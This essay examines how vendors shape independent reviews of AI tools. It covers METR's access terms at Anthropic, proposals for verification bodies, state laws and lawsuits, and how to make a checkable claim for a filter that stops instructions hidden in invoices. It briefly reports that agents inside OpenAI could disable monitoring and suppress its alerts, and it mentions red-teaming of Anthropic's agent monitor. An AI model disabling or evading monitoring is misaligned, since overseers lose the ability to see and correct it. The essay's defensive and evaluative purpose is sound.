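A vendor can influence a review by choosing the reviewer, paying for the work, setting the criteria, limiting access, editing the draft or withholding the results. Evolv used several of these at once, so the case can't show how much each one contributed.

Whoever pays for a review usually also chooses the reviewer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how this arrangement failed with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies therefore had a reason to be lenient, and investors relied on ratings that understated the risk.

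A reviewer can also depend on a company without taking its money. The evaluation non-profit METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that these benefits "incentivize" a cordial relationship with the companies.

The criteria can hide a failure even if the reviewers score everything honestly. High scores for trivial requirements can outweigh a low score for detection, as in the Evolv test.

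Companies can limit reviewers' access by withholding data or allowing too little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release. According to NPR, it got four. A voluntary standard adopted by several evaluators states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and disclosed how little time it had.

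Edits to a draft can be justified. NCS4 hadn't tested large harmless items such as laptops and umbrellas, so "may produce false alerts" is arguably more accurate than "will". But the evaluators' advice to be open about the knife results contained no error, and leaving it out made the public report less informative.

### The best of five reviews

A vendor that can withhold results can also commission several reviews and publish the best. Suppose a false claim has a 20% chance of passing any one review. If the vendor commissions five reviews and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that the claim passes at least one of them is:

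1 − 0.80⁵ ≈ 0.67, or 67%

The vendor can then truthfully advertise that its product passed an independent review, and it may sincerely believe that the four reviewers who failed the product made mistakes.

The effect on the buyer depends on what the vendor discloses. Suppose also that a true claim has a 90% chance of passing each review, and that the buyer starts with 50% confidence in the claim:

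| What the buyer learns | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| The product passed the only review | 82% |
| The product passed at least one of five, and the vendor hides the other results | 60% |
| The product passed one and failed four | 0.1% |

A buyer who sees only the pass and doesn't know about the other four reviews will be about 82% confident in a claim that deserves 0.1% confidence. If the reviewers all use the same test data, their results will tend to agree, and commissioning more reviews will help the vendor less.

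Extra reviews can cost a vendor little compared with its sales. The NCS4 test has an estimated price of about $20,000, and five reviews at that price would cost $100,000. NBC Chicago reports that one Ohio school district signed a $3 million contract with Evolv. Buyers of any product would find it hard to tell if a vendor had shopped around for reviewers, though IPVM doesn't accuse Evolv of doing so.

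Withholding a single failed review creates a different problem, because buyers can't tell a product that failed from one that nobody has reviewed. Another vendor's pass is no less reliable as a result. A public register would solve both problems if reviewers had to enter each review before testing began, because a missing result would then be visible.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

Some AI companies have begun to give up part of this control. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that under this arrangement, METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks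 a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

These terms followed a dispute. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

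Only METR has the fullest version of the arrangement. Anthropic is developing three levels:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; redactions possible, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

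At the first level, Anthropic could still block an unfavourable report.

Anthropic keeps considerable power even over METR's work. It chooses its evaluators and withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak the architecture. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when they really matter. Withholding them could affect METR's conclusions. A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

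METR has much more freedom to publish than it once did. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR says that it did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to disclose its findings. It asked people not to call that work an audit.

By May 2026, before it had employee-like access, METR had published a critical review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected to a staff survey that had a small sample and questions that weren't detailed enough. This is good evidence that a reviewer can depend on a company for access and still publish an unfavourable review.

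Readers still can't check everything in such a review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relies substantially on unpublished evidence. METR tries to mark where that evidence influenced its own conclusions, so readers know what they have to take on trust.

Critics doubt that reviewers can stay independent while working inside a company. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo worries that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will come to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

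Both were responding to Anthropic's September proposal, before the company announced its detailed terms for METR, but those terms don't remove the problem. Chiodo also says auditors mainly need access to people, because they can't get anything done with a million documents. Reviewers can hardly question staff at length without getting to know them. Companies can reduce this risk by rotating reviewers, but they probably can't eliminate it.

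### Proposals for independent verification organisations

Anthropic's terms are voluntary, and the company decides whom to invite. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed taking that choice away from companies. Under their plan, licensed bodies called independent verification organisations would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. All four researchers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a stake in the field's growth.

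The plan deals with each of the vendor's powers:

- **Choice and payment.** Companies would pay compulsory fees into a pooled fund, and a separately governed administrator would select, assign and pay the reviewers. A reviewer couldn't sell advice to the companies it evaluates.
- **Criteria.** The reviewer would record the question, system version, methods and evidence needed before testing, and would have to justify later changes.
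- **Access.** An arbitration authority would settle disputes over information. The reviewer could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't get a pass by withholding data.
- **Editing.** The company could respond to the findings and dispute them, but a separate panel of reviewers would examine technical disputes, and unresolved ones would stay on the record.
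- **Withholding.** The company and the oversight body would receive the full report. The public would get a statement of what the reviewer examined, the overall result and its limitations.

The fund would also have a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original reviewers could block its use.

For buyers, the rules on publication are the weakest part of the plan. A public statement with an overall result and a list of limitations could leave out the detection rate for knives, as NCS4's report did. Kalkar and colleagues would give more detail to a company that uses the system under review, but someone still choosing between products might see only the public statement. The plan would be stronger if it required public results for each category.

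Kalkar and colleagues borrow parts of their plan from existing institutions. American public companies pay mandatory fees to the board that oversees their auditors, and drug makers pay fees that fund the government's review of their clinical trials. Britain's financial regulator can require a firm to pay for an expert review of itself. AI has no comparable system yet. The researchers acknowledge that the criteria and institutions for certifying AI evaluators don't exist, and that many evaluation methods still need validation.

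### Illinois's audit duty and California's register

A few American states have begun to legislate. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the position as of October 2026:

| Law | Enacted | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Requires large developers of the most capable models to have annual independent audits covering catastrophic risks, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | September 2026 | Lets organisations apply for official status as independent verification organisations, with a 2028 deadline for designation |
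| California AB 1405 | September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 |

Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires anyone to undergo an audit. NPR overlooked it when reporting in autumn 2026 that no law required third-party evaluations, though the audit duty had not yet begun. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. But the law doesn't name a body to approve them, so developers may still be able to choose among qualified firms.

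California's SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire a designated organisation. The register under AB 1405 may help buyers identify auditors, but registration alone won't stop a vendor from commissioning five registered auditors and publishing the best result.

None of these laws would require a review of the bank's invoice filter. The Illinois duty applies to the largest developers and concerns catastrophic risks, but most assurance tools come from smaller companies and deal with more ordinary harms. For now, the vendor and the reviewer settle most of these questions in their contract.

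### Should vendors pay for their own reviews?

The vendor is often the only party willing to pay for a review, because each customer would prefer that another customer paid and the vendor gains from every sale that a good review brings in.

A vendor that commissions a review also has a reason to cooperate, and can give the reviewers settings, logs and time with its engineers. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and, according to METR, discovered several new vulnerabilities. Outsiders couldn't have run that test without Anthropic's help. They can sometimes do useful work without a vendor's cooperation, though. IPVM informally tested an Evolv scanner at a customer's venue and found that it didn't detect metals without iron in them, such as aluminium.

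Companies also normally pay the firms that audit their accounts. But those auditors work under rules that mostly don't apply to reviewers of AI tools. American law bars them from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and a public oversight board inspects samples of their work. The comparison therefore supports client-paid review only if similar safeguards exist.

The main objection to client-paid review is that the reviewer may want the client's next contract. Without falsifying anything, a reviewer can please a client by choosing slightly easier cases, stopping an adaptive test a little early or describing a serious weakness mildly, and readers will seldom notice. METR says it takes no payment for its risk assessments and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it risks much less by offending a company than a small testing firm that depends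 on a few vendors for its income.

In the Evolv case, however, payment seems to have done less harm than control of publication. The evaluators in a test that Evolv paid for still recorded that some knives got through every time and recommended telling customers. If NCS4 had insisted, before accepting the money, on the right to publish all eight scores, buyers would have known about the knives in March 2022.

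A reviewer can include that right in its contract, along with a deadline for the vendor's comments and a requirement to disclose the fee. These terms would prevent most of what went wrong with the Evolv report, but the reviewer would still have an incentive to please the vendor to get more work. Removing that incentive requires someone other than the vendor to choose the reviewer.

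## How to write a coverage claim that others can check

A review is useful only if the vendor's claim is specific enough to be wrong, whoever chooses the reviewer. If the vendor of the bank's invoice filter advertises that its product "covers 100% of AI agent threats", it hasn't said which threats it means or what counts as covering them.

### Rewriting "covers 100% of AI agent threats"

The vendor first names a threat list, the December 2025 version of OWASP's ten risks for AI agents. It can no longer claim 100% coverage against this list. The filter reads documents, so it can't stop an agent from misusing its permissions or deleting files. It deals with one of the ten risks, goal hijacking, and only when the attacker's instructions arrive in a document, so the vendor changes the claim to "covers part of one of OWASP's ten risks".

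The vendor then states the product's version and settings, because a customer who runs the filter in report-only mode gets no blocking. It also limits the claim to PDF invoices with readable text, in English and Portuguese. The testers used no other documents, so the claim can't extend to scanned images or web pages. Instead of "covers", the vendor writes that the filter holds an invoice before the AI assistant reads it.

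Then the vendor adds the test results to the claim. Suppose the filter held 410 of 500 malicious invoices and 14 of 2,000 harmless ones. The vendor gives each rate with its 95% confidence interval. These intervals assume independent cases, so the vendor also says that the testers wrote each attack separately.

With the exclusions, the tester, the payer and an expiry date, the claim might read:

> Version 4.2 of our filter, at its default threshold and with blocking switched on, addresses the part of goal hijacking that uses instructions hidden in invoices. Goal hijacking is one of the ten risks in OWASP's December 2025 list for AI agents. In June 2026, the filter held 410 of 500 malicious invoices before the AI assistant read them (82%; 95% confidence interval 78% to 85%). It also held 14 of 2,000 harmless invoices (0.7%; 0.4% to 1.2%). All were PDFs with readable text, in English or Portuguese,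 and each attack was new. The test excluded scanned images, emails, web pages and attackers who adapt to the filter. The figures apply only to invoices that the customer sends through the filter. Example Testing Ltd chose the cases, and we paid it a fixed fee of $40,000. Nobody else outside our company has tested this version. This claim expires on 30 June 2027, or earlier if we change the detector or its default threshold.

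The sentence about other tests is there because a vendor could have commissioned several and published only the best result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, includes similar questions, such as whether anyone ran the evaluation on earlier versions without reporting the results, and whether the tested version differs from the released one.

The full text is too long for an advertisement, but a banner has room for "held 82% of malicious invoices in an outside test we paid for" and a link to the rest. The vendor would have to drop the "100%" everywhere, since many buyers will never follow the link.

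### What the buyer can check after installation

The bank can find out how much traffic bypasses the filter by listing every application that sends documents to an AI model and comparing the list with the filter's logs for the same week. If the list has 14 applications and the logs show 11, three are probably bypassing it. The bank can also compare document counts. If the payment system recorded 9,000 invoices and the filter recorded 8,100, one in ten bypassed the filter. The bank should build its list from separate records, such as AI providers' bills and network logs, because a list taken from the filter's settings would omit the applications that bypass it. Even a careful list will miss an employee who pastes invoices into a chatbot on a private phone.

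The bank can check that the filter works on a particular route by sending test invoices. Each comes from a made-up supplier and contains a harmless hidden instruction, such as to add a certain word to the assistant's summary. The payment system is set up never to pay that supplier's account number. Neither the vendor nor the staff who handle alerts should know the account number or the timing, because they may then treat the tests differently from real invoices.

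A test invoice that gets through may reveal that someone has switched the filter off, set it to report only, or forgotten to connect a new application. The bank should repeat these tests regularly because monitoring can stop without anyone noticing. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. But a filter that catches a few familiar test invoices may miss most new attacks.

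Past invoices are the best material for measuring false alarms. People label a random sample of perhaps 5,000 without seeing the filter's decisions, and the bank runs the sample through a separate copy of the filter. If the filter flags 90 harmless invoices, its false-positive rate is about 1.8%, well above the 0.7% in the claim. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) explains why the bank needs its own sample. It reports a detection rate of 68.8% for one guardrail on a test set that included deliberately difficult cases, and warns that the rate on real traffic is unknown until someone measures a representative sample. But the bank's sample will probably contain too few attacks to measure detection well. The labellers may also overlook well-hidden instructions, and past invoices can't include attacks that appeared later.

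The bank also needs to know what happened after each alert. It can take the alerts that staff confirmed as real attacks, add those from the test invoices, and compare the time of each hold with the time the payment would have left. A random sample of all alerts would be less useful because most may be false alarms, where staff were right to release the invoice. Tracing the alerts shows which ones nobody read, which ones staff closed without looking, and which holds came too late. It can't reveal attacks that never raised an alert.

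The bank can use the log comparison and the alert trace to estimate two of the three shares that make up deployment coverage. It still needs a test with several hundred labelled attacks to estimate the third, the detection rate.

### Events that should trigger a new review

An expiry date deals with slow changes, such as new habits among criminals. Other changes can make a result out of date overnight, so the bank and the vendor should agree on a list of them in the contract, and the vendor should have to announce changes to the product before it releases them. For the invoice filter, the list might be:

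| Event | What may change | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the detection model | Both error rates | The whole test, on new cases |
| Someone changes the threshold | Both error rates, usually in opposite directions | The scoring, using the detector's recorded scores if they are available |
| The bank starts accepting invoices through a web portal | The share that reaches the filter, and the kinds of document | The log comparison, the test invoices, and a labelled sample from the portal |
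| The bank puts a new AI model behind its assistant | How often the assistant obeys an instruction that the filter missed | A test of the filter and the assistant together |
| The bank lets the assistant send payments as well as prepare them | The damage from a miss, and the time left to stop it | The alert trace |
| A serious miss | Possibly any of these | An investigation, then a test on new attacks of the same kind |

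The parties have to define "serious" in advance, since a claim of 82% allows for some misses. A sensible definition might include any miss that leads to a wrong payment and any three misses of the same kind within a month. Repeated misses of one kind may mean that criminals have found a gap, in which case the old detection rate no longer applies to the attacks the bank receives.

### The AI Assurance Lab at UMass Chan

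The AI Assurance Lab at UMass Chan Medical School has written similar rules for its assessments of AI systems that answer doctors' questions as part of their continuing medical education (CME). Each assessment applies to one activity, system version, configuration, group of learners and intended use, according to the school's *AI-Enabled CME Assessment*. The company has to describe the system's known limitations and the situations in which nobody should use it, as the school's *Preparing for an Assessment* explains. Most of the procedure would also suit a review of a detector.

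The lab at UMass Chan Medical School tests each system on 25 clinical scenarios. The school's *Independence and Safeguards* describes how the lab fixes the scenarios, the guides to the expected responses and the scoring criteria before anyone reviews the system's output. The lab's fee doesn't depend on a favourable result.

Before the lab finishes its report, the company may see a draft and correct factual errors about the system, its version and configuration, the workflow and the test conditions. It can't change the criteria or control the ratings. Under this rule, Evolv could have told NCS4 that the scanner NCS4 tested was the wrong version, but the rule would not have allowed Evolv's request to delete a score of 2.3.

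If the company fixes a problem and wants another test, the lab decides whether the system needs a limited or full reassessment. The two sides confirm the scope, schedule and fee in writing before work begins. UMass Chan Medical School's *Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment* lists the changes that may trigger a reassessment, including a new model, altered instructions to the model, new sources of evidence, different safety controls and a new group of learners. It also covers changes that may affect commercial influence, which an outside tester could easily miss by looking only at the system's answers.

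The lab says that its assessment is not a certification, an endorsement or an assurance of future performance. It also says that its scenarios don't represent every possible question, because it chose them deliberately. Even if they had been a random sample, a system that handled all 25 correctly could fail up to 11% of the time, by the formula for a clean test. A detector review would need many more cases. Because companies choose to apply, the lab also has a reason to please them.

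### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The states coordinated the suits and share lawyers. Their allegations are untested. The main one, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful.

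The disputed statements include much more than published test results. Bernard and Hendrix mention OpenAI's age ratings for its app and its pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, which the states say it didn't keep. Arizona sued under its Consumer Fraud Act. Its complaint, quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*, treats the 13+ rating in Apple's App Store as a representation that violence, sexual content and similar material are infrequent in ChatGPT. Idaho alleges that OpenAI misled the public into believing that ChatGPT "puts safety first", according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*.

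Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports an allegation that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. "Adequate" could mean many things. If a company has said which version it tested, what it tested for and what it found, a court can compare the statement with the records. Otherwise the two sides have to argue about what an ordinary parent would have understood the claim to mean.

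OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. All the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections, but the states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. A claim that gives a date and names the version would at least show which product the evidence has to match.

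In *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) describe a legal theory with two parts, that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and that it designed the product in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. The states also object to the collection of children's data, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Neely (2026), a former lawyer who advises companies on AI, describes the theory too narrowly in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, saying that it concerns what OpenAI said and not whether the model is dangerous.

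The part about marketing applies most directly to makers of assurance tools, as the FTC's cases against Workado and Evolv had already shown. It can also apply to their customers. Neely points out that any company that uses AI to serve the public makes promises in its terms and sales material, so a bank that repeats its vendor's "100%" claim to its own customers has made the claim itself.

Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that the states want financial penalties, an end to practices they consider deceptive, and clear disclosure of the risks of OpenAI's products. In November, California filed its own suit, which also calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

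A precise claim limits what the vendor has promised. A customer who has read that 18% of the malicious test invoices got through can hardly say that the vendor hid the misses. The test report behind the figure is also the kind of "competent and reliable evidence" that the FTC's order requires of Workado, provided that qualified people did the work properly. A precise figure does give an opponent something to disprove, whereas American courts often treat obvious boasts as sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on. But even a claim as vague as "puts safety first" is now in a complaint.

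### Attackers, secret tests and small vendors

Vendors object that a detailed claim helps attackers, and sometimes it does. For example, a criminal who reads the rewritten claim learns that nobody tested the filter on scanned images. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, acknowledges that publishing certain details could enable misuse. It still says reports should give the exact model version and explain the threat that the test addresses.

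The invoice filter's vendor can likewise publish its exclusions without revealing the attacks that worked. Publishing the exclusions helps criminals less than it might seem, since a criminal can often learn that scanned invoices get through by sending one. Without the published exclusions, a customer might learn this only after losing money. If a gap is easy to exploit and the vendor expects to close it soon, the vendor can tell customers privately first and publish the gap after a fixed period.

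When test cases are secret, readers can't check that the cases were fair or that the reviewers didn't swap some of them after seeing the results. To rule out swapping, reviewers can publish a hash before testing. A hash is a short code calculated from the file of test cases. An auditor who later receives the file can recalculate the code, which won't match the published one if the file has changed. *Evaluation Cards* has a place for reporting such commitments.

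A sealed set can still be poor, so a second reviewer can sign a confidentiality agreement and relabel a random sample to check its quality. The original reviewers can also publish the whole set once they stop using it, so that others can check it. Buyers can also look at who did the testing. CHAI (2025), a coalition that works on AI in healthcare, certifies providers of assurance services against criteria that include disclosing conflicts of interest and protecting developers' intellectual property. Certification is some evidence of a tester's good conduct, but a certified tester can still write a poor test.

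Cost is the hardest problem for small vendors, and sharing a test reduces it. If preparing the invoices costs $60,000 and running them through one product costs $5,000, a vendor testing alone would pay $65,000, while ten vendors sharing the invoices would pay $11,000 each. UMass Chan Medical School's *Scenario Packages* describes the same kind of saving, since developing a set of scenarios is mostly a one-time effort and the lab can reuse the set in later assessments.

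Reusing a test makes it harder to keep secret. The UMass lab restricts access to its 25 scenarios, but a company whose system records users' questions could have them all after its first assessment. Vendors that run their filters on their own servers would also receive every shared invoice. The testers would therefore have to test all ten products at about the same time and write new attacks for the next round. That raises the cost again, though ten vendors can still split it. A shared test also suits only products that do the same job, so a vendor with an unusual product may have nobody to share with.

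A vendor without an outside test can make a smaller claim. If its own staff test the filter on 100 malicious invoices and it catches 82, the vendor can publish the 82% with a confidence interval of 73% to 88%, add the false-positive rate, and say that it ran the test itself. Buyers should trust this result less than one from an outside test, but they can repeat the test on their own invoices.
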